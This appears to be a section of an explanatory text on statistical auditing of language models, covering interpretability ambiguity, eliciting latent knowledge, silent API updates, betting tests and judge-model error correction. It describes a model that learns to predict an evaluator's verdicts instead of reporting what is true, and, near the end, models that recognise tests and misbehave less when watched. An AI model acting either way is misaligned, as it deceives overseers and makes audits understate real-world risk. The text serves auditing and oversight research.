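An auditor who can read a model's weights and activations has more evidence, but that evidence may also support many explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which equals 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

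Researchers who explain networks mechanistically often start by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its units as logical operations consistent with their activations.

Researchers can also start with a proposed algorithm and look for units that play the role of its intermediate steps. To test a match, they change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network and check whether both give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms that both passed this test perfectly and together matched the network in 159 different ways.

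When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. None of the networks had exactly one circuit reading.

These counts may exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four inputs (plus some added noise), so an explanation has few chances to fail. A language model processes far more varied text, so a wrong explanation has to pass many more tests. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who thinks it disappears should show why. However, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

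They also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Whether uniqueness matters to an auditor depends on what the auditor wants to know. If every valid explanation of the shopping assistant includes a step that detects weddings, it doesn't matter which units perform the step. If some explanations include a step that detects weddings and others include one that detects customers who are unlikely to compare prices, the auditor needs prompts or interventions for which these explanations make different predictions.

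### Asking the model what it believes

An auditor who cannot read a model's beliefs from its internals could train it to report them. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of how to do this "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) formalises the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes for decisions and their rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the system has the variable's value when it decides.

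They use one diagram for the real environment and another for the model's beliefs about it. An answer is truthful if it matches the variable's real value, and honest if it matches the value that is most probable according to the model's diagram. For example, a football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can give an honest answer that isn't truthful.

Suppose developers train a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct. Let Y be whether the code is correct, E a human evaluator's verdict and R the model's response. The model earns a reward of 1 if R = E and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training examples, then E = Y on all of them, and a model can earn the full reward either by reporting what is probably true or by predicting what the evaluator would say. After training, these two policies give different answers on code with a bug too subtle for the evaluator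 to notice. An honest model responds "incorrect", while a model that predicts the evaluator's verdict, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, responds "correct".

They prove that a training method with no preference among models that perform optimally in training may produce the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable model will be an evaluation simulator. The first theorem doesn't show how often training produces a simulator, and a method that uses a model's internals to favour honest models might avoid producing one.

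In an audit, H would be whether the model is honest or an evaluation simulator. Both give the same responses to questions the evaluator gets right. Their responses to other questions differ, but an auditor with the same abilities as the evaluator can't tell which response is right. An auditor with better tools, such as the ability to run the code, may find bugs that the evaluator missed and check whether the model had reported them. But a model that predicts the verdicts of a more skilled evaluator would also pass this check.

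Friedl and colleagues explicitly assume that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables and differ only in what they believe about them. They also assume that each question refers unambiguously to one of those variables, and that the model is never mistaken about what it observes. They say it is unclear what an honest answer would be if the variable corresponds to nothing in the model's representation of the world. Their impossibility result therefore holds even in a favourable case, where "what the model believes about Y" has a definite meaning.

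### Categories that come from the responses

Auditors often do not know what to measure until they have read some replies. Suppose an auditor sends 400 prompts to the shopping assistant, and a coin flip decides whether each prompt mentions a wedding. After reading the replies, the auditor notices that some urge the customer to buy quickly, and makes this a category. Let g be the rule that assigns a reply to a category.

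Like any suspicion that comes from reading replies, the category may reflect chance. It may also depend on the coin flips that decided which prompts mentioned a wedding, even if the auditor didn't know the results. With different flips, the assistant would have written different replies, and the auditor might have noticed festive language instead of urgency. The value that g gives to one reply would then depend on which other prompts mentioned a wedding, so an effect on "the category" would have no fixed meaning.

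A permutation test can still show that mentioning a wedding has some effect, as long as the auditor formed the category without seeing the coin flips. But the test doesn't give a meaningful measure of how large the effect is.

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) proposes splitting the data at random. The auditor uses one part to develop g, revising it as often as necessary, then estimates the effect using only the other part. Since g doesn't depend on the coin flips in the second part, each reply in that part has a fixed value. The split also guards against chance patterns, just as fresh replies would. Writing all the categories before reading any replies would have the same advantages, but the auditor would probably miss important categories.

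Suppose each part has 200 replies, and the second part is split evenly between replies to prompts that mention a wedding and replies to prompts that do not. If 38 of the 100 wedding replies and 22 of the other 100 urge a quick purchase, the estimated effect is 16 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 29 points. Using all 400 replies would have narrowed the interval by about 30 percent. This loss of precision matters most when texts are scarce, as with parliamentary speeches.

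Splitting the data does not show that "urges a quick purchase" corresponds to anything in the model's weights. Another auditor with a different split may choose "sounds festive" and estimate a different effect, and both estimates may be correct. The guarantee applies only to the rule g that the auditor fixed before looking at the second part of the data. If a judge model applies that rule, the auditor must also fix the judge's version and instructions beforehand.

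## What if the model or the measuring instrument changes during the test?

Even if the auditor fixes the judge model's version and instructions, the model being tested may still change. Most of the tests so far assume that the replies to a prompt are independent draws from one fixed distribution, P(R | Q = q). This requires that the weights W, and everything between the auditor and the model, stay the same throughout the test, and that no reply affects another.

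### Updates during an audit

A provider can change a model's weights, system prompt or safety filters without changing its public name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, report that DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found no way for an outsider to check that the model answering a request is the one in the company's published safety evaluation. An auditor can often request a dated version, but has to trust that the label is accurate.

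Changes are common enough to affect a test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each request contained only the letter "x" and asked for one token. They averaged each candidate token's log-probability over many requests and looked for lasting shifts in those averages. On 14 endpoints at one host, Fireworks, they detected nine changes, or 2.2 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a month-long audit of one endpoint has about a 17 percent chance of spanning a change. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, and most endpoints do not return log-probabilities.

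*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers an alternative for endpoints that return only text. It uses prompts on which the model is nearly tied between two tokens. Suppose one token's score is ahead by 0.01. At a temperature of 0.01, the model picks that token 73 percent of the time. If an update puts it behind by 0.01, the share falls to 27 percent. At a temperature of 1, the same update would move the share by only half a percentage point.

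An update can also look like an effect of the prompt. Suppose the shopping assistant names brand A in 50 percent of replies on Monday and 70 percent on Tuesday, after an update, whether or not the customer mentions a wedding. An auditor who sends 100 ordinary prompts on Monday and 100 wedding prompts on Tuesday will see a difference of about 20 points, with a p-value near 0.004. Sending all 200 prompts in random order avoids this error. The update then affects both groups equally on average, and a permutation test of whether weddings matter keeps its intended false positive rate.

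### Routing, caching and memory

Some providers route requests between several versions of a model. If they choose a version at random for each request, the replies are still independent, although they come from a mixture of models. If they send a whole session to one version, the replies within that session are no longer independent. Suppose half of all sessions go to a version that names brand A 80 percent of the time, and half to one that names it 20 percent of the time. The assistant is even-handed overall, but the earlier test with 20 replies rejects in 40 percent of sessions instead of 2.1 percent.

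Caching can have a more extreme effect. If a provider stores a reply and returns it whenever the same prompt arrives, 20 requests yield one reply and 19 copies. All 20 name the same brand, so the test rejects whenever that brand is A. (Storing only the model's processing of the prompt, to save time, does not have this effect.)

Within one conversation, each reply becomes part of the next prompt, so an assistant that has recommended brand A once may keep doing so for consistency. Starting a new conversation for each prompt removes this dependence, unless the provider keeps a memory of the user across conversations.

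### Fifty prompts, ten times each

Even when every conversation is new and the model stays fixed, replies to the same prompt resemble one another more than replies to different prompts do. Suppose an auditor sends 50 shopping prompts ten times each, and 56 percent of the 500 replies name brand A. If the replies were 500 independent observations, the standard error under an even split would be 2.2 percentage points and the p-value would be 0.007.

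Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example that shows how far off this can be. Let each prompt have its own rate of naming brand A, with the rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of the overall share is then

(1/12)/50 + (1/6)/500 = 0.002.

Here 1/12 is the variance of the rates across prompts, and 1/6 is the average variance of a single reply around its prompt's rate. The standard error is the square root of 0.002, or 4.5 percentage points, and the p-value is 0.18. An auditor who ignored the grouping would have a false positive rate of about 33 percent instead of 5 percent.

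The 500 replies give only as much precision as 125 independent ones. More repeats would shrink only the second term, so even repeating the same 50 prompts endlessly would give no more precision than asking 150 different prompts once each. *GYROval* (2026) gives the general rule from survey sampling. With K replies per prompt and a correlation of ρ between replies to the same prompt, the variance is 1 + ρ(K − 1) times as large as for independent replies. In this example ρ is 1/3 and K is 10, so the factor is 4.

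The auditor can get the right standard error by averaging the ten replies to each prompt and treating the 50 averages as the data. This works less well with few groups. *GYROval* reports false positive rates of 8 to 12 percent for nominal 5 percent tests with 11 to 20 groups. Different prompts can also form a group, such as several questions about one passage. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

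The larger standard error applies to claims about shopping prompts in general. If the auditor cares only about these 50 prompts, the first term drops out and the standard error is 1.8 points.

### Has the behaviour shifted?

Two replies to the same prompt usually differ even if nothing has changed. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, separate a real shift from this ordinary variation in four steps:

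1. Collect k replies under each of two conditions, such as before and after a suspected update, or with two versions of a prompt.
2. Embed the replies. Compute the similarity of every pair within the first set, and of every pair with one reply from each set.
3. Measure how much the two collections of similarities differ.
4. Shuffle the replies between the sets and repeat steps 2 and 3 many times to get a p-value, as in other permutation tests.

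The similarities within the first set show how much replies vary even when the model stays the same. The auditor has to shuffle the replies rather than the similarities, because similarities that share a reply are correlated. As with other two-sample tests, the replies must be independent draws, so an update partway through collecting either set would violate the test's statistical assumptions.

Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 a medical question with and without an instruction to play a role. The difference was 0.32 for a comedian (p < 0.001) and 0.22 for a doctor, which was not significant. A difference well above zero can therefore be ordinary variation, and an auditor who reported only its size could mistake it for a shift.

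The replies may differ in distribution even when the test does not reject, because the embedding may miss the change. In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues altered patients' details in medical prompts, including some that should have changed the recommendation and some that should not. With the threshold set so that at most 5 percent of irrelevant alterations counted as shifts, the test detected at most 23 percent of the relevant ones in any of eight models. The experiment does not show whether the models ignored the relevant details or the test missed real changes.

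False alarms also add up when an auditor keeps testing for change. Independent weekly tests at the 5 percent significance level have a 93 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections require the auditor to know the number of tests in advance, which is awkward when monitoring has no planned end.

### Testing by betting

An auditor can instead bet against the null hypothesis. In the brand audit, the null hypothesis is that replies split evenly between A and B, and the auditor suspects that 80 percent name A. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 whenever a reply names A, and multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 whenever a reply names B. The bet is fair under the null hypothesis because 1.6 and 0.4 average 1. The stake tends to grow only if the null hypothesis fits the replies poorly.

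| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | A | A | B | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Stake | 1.60 | 2.56 | 1.02 | 1.64 | 2.62 | 4.19 | 6.71 | 10.74 | 17.18 | 27.49 |

The auditor rejects as soon as the stake reaches 20, which happens here at the tenth reply. The false positive rate is at most 5 percent, even if the auditor checks after every reply and would have continued indefinitely. This is because fair bets keep the average stake at 1 across many audits of neutral assistants, even when each auditor stops on reaching 20. If more than one audit in 20 reached a stake of 20, those audits alone would push the average above 1. This bound is called Ville's inequality. For a false positive rate of at most α, the threshold is 1/α.

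If the true rate is 80 percent, the stake reaches 20 after about 17 replies on average. If the true rate is 60 percent, the same bets tend to lose, because they are set for a higher rate of replies naming A. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would suit that rate, but the stake would take about 150 replies on average to reach 20. The auditor can use earlier replies to set each bet instead of keeping one pair of multipliers for the whole test, provided each bet is fixed before the next reply arrives. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), tests of this kind control false positives even when the sampling method is unknown.

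A betting test still needs a null hypothesis that accounts for dependence. If a whole session goes to the version that names brand A 80 percent of the time, the early replies make later ones predictable, and the auditor will almost certainly reject the null. That rejection is correct for the session but not for the service as a whole.

### An application to language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to compare a model's current version with an earlier one. The auditor sends each prompt to both versions and scores the replies from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. Let b be the earlier version's score and b′ the current version's. The auditor multiplies the stake by

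1 + φ(b) − φ(b′),

where φ is a small neural network trained on the scores from earlier prompts to make the stake grow. If φ gives 0.10 for b and −0.05 for b′, the stake grows by 15 percent. If both versions have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average and the bet is fair. An auditor who wants to ignore small changes can divide each multiplier by e^ε, where ε is the largest change to tolerate.

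To evaluate the test, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80 percent of shifts even for the versions closest to the original Llama 3. When both sets of replies came from the same model, it raised false alarms less than 5 percent of the time. When applied to translation quality, it nearly always distinguished Llama 3 from a better translation model within 100 prompts, after allowing for the difference that better prompting would make.

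The auditor needs continued access to the earlier version of the model or a large store of its replies. The method is also not designed to find backdoors, because behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger barely affects the distribution of scores.

### Correcting a judge model's errors

The scores themselves may be wrong. Suppose a judge model flags 6 percent of 10,000 replies as harmful. Its sensitivity, the probability that it flags a harmful reply, is 0.90. Its specificity, the probability that it passes a harmless one, is 0.95. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction from medical screening:

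true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This gives (0.06 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01/0.85, or about 1.2 percent. Of the 10,000 replies, about 118 are harmful and the judge flags 106 of them. It also flags about 494 of the 9,882 harmless ones, so more than 80 percent of its flags are wrong.

When the behaviour is rare, the correction is very sensitive to the judge's specificity. The corrected rate would be zero if the specificity were 0.94 and 2.3 percent if it were 0.96. The auditor has to estimate the judge's error rates from replies that people have also labelled. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless labelled replies, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the corrected rate from zero to about 4 percent. Labelling more replies by machine would hardly narrow this interval.

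### A few human labels and many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels differently. People label a small random sample of the replies under audit, and the auditor corrects their result for any sign that the sample was unusual. The formula, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives it, is

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate in all replies − machine rate in the sample),

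where λ controls how much weight the judge gets. Suppose people find 8 harmful replies in a random sample of 500, and the judge flags 34 of the same 500. The human rate is 1.6 percent. The judge's rate is 6.8 percent in the sample but 6 percent overall, so the sample probably contains slightly too many harmful replies. With λ = 1, the estimate is 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8 percent. With the weight that minimises the variance, about 0.18 for this judge, it is about 1.5 percent.

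The best weight is low because most of the judge's flags are false alarms. With a harm rate of 1.2 percent, adding even an unlimited number of machine labels to the 500 human labels would reduce the variance by only about 15 percent. If half of all replies were harmful, the same judge would reduce it by about 72 percent, making the estimate as precise as one from about 1,800 human labels alone. A judge model therefore saves the least human work on rare behaviours, for which auditors need the most replies.

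Prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled sample to be representative of the replies under audit. The correction that Lee and colleagues use works even if harmful replies are more common in the labelled data than in the audited replies, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both sets. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) combines prediction-powered inference with betting, so an auditor can stop paying for human labels once the stake is high enough.

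### When the judge errs differently on two groups

If a judge has the same error rates on two models, its errors shrink the measured difference between them but don't reverse it, whereas unequal error rates can create a difference where none exists. Suppose 2 percent of each model's replies are harmful and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for the first model and 0.92 for the second, perhaps because the second writes longer replies. The judge then flags 6.7 percent of the first model's replies and 9.6 percent of the second's. Correcting both rates with the first model's error rates widens the false difference from 2.9 to 3.5 points. Collecting more machine labels would not remove this difference, but would make the auditor more confident in it.

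Fiedler found a case where the error reversed a comparison. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at recognising Gemma's wrong answers.

| Method | Estimated advantage for Gemma (points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
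| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Only prediction-powered inference, which used human labels for each model, gave the correct direction of the difference with confidence, but its interval still excluded the true difference. The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, and no correction fully made up for that. An auditor comparing two groups therefore needs human labels from both to check the judge's error rates before relying on a correction.

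The two groups can also be one model's replies from different dates. If the auditor labels January's replies in January and June's in June, an update to the judge may look like a change in the audited model. The auditor can avoid this by labelling all the replies together, in random order, with a fixed version of the judge.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also respond differently because it detects that it is being tested. This can happen without any change to its weights, and its replies may still be independent draws from a fixed distribution. The statistical test can then be valid for the prompts the auditor sent, but its result may not apply to ordinary use.

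Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of ordinary conversations but only 0.1 percent of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 90 percent of the auditor's prompts as tests. It will then misbehave on about 0.6 percent of the auditor's prompts. With 300 prompts, the auditor has a 17 percent chance of seeing no misbehaviour and reporting an upper limit of 1 percent, a fifth of the true rate in ordinary use. Sending more prompts of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate of the 0.6 percent rate.

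*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence that leading models, when asked, can tell test transcripts from those of ordinary use much better than chance. In experiments from 2025, researchers strengthened or weakened models' internal representation of being tested. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. A test that finds no misbehaviour may therefore understate the risk in ordinary use, and misbehaviour in a test may be a reaction to being tested.

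The evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which saying that they were being tested had little effect on how reasoning models behaved. But a model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognised the test.

An auditor can test whether a model reacts to being told it is under evaluation by adding a line that says so to a random half of the prompts. A difference in outputs between the halves would show that the line matters. No difference would be harder to interpret, because the model might have recognised both halves as tests from other features of the prompts. Using prompts from real conversations reduces that risk but may not remove every cue. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment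 because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.
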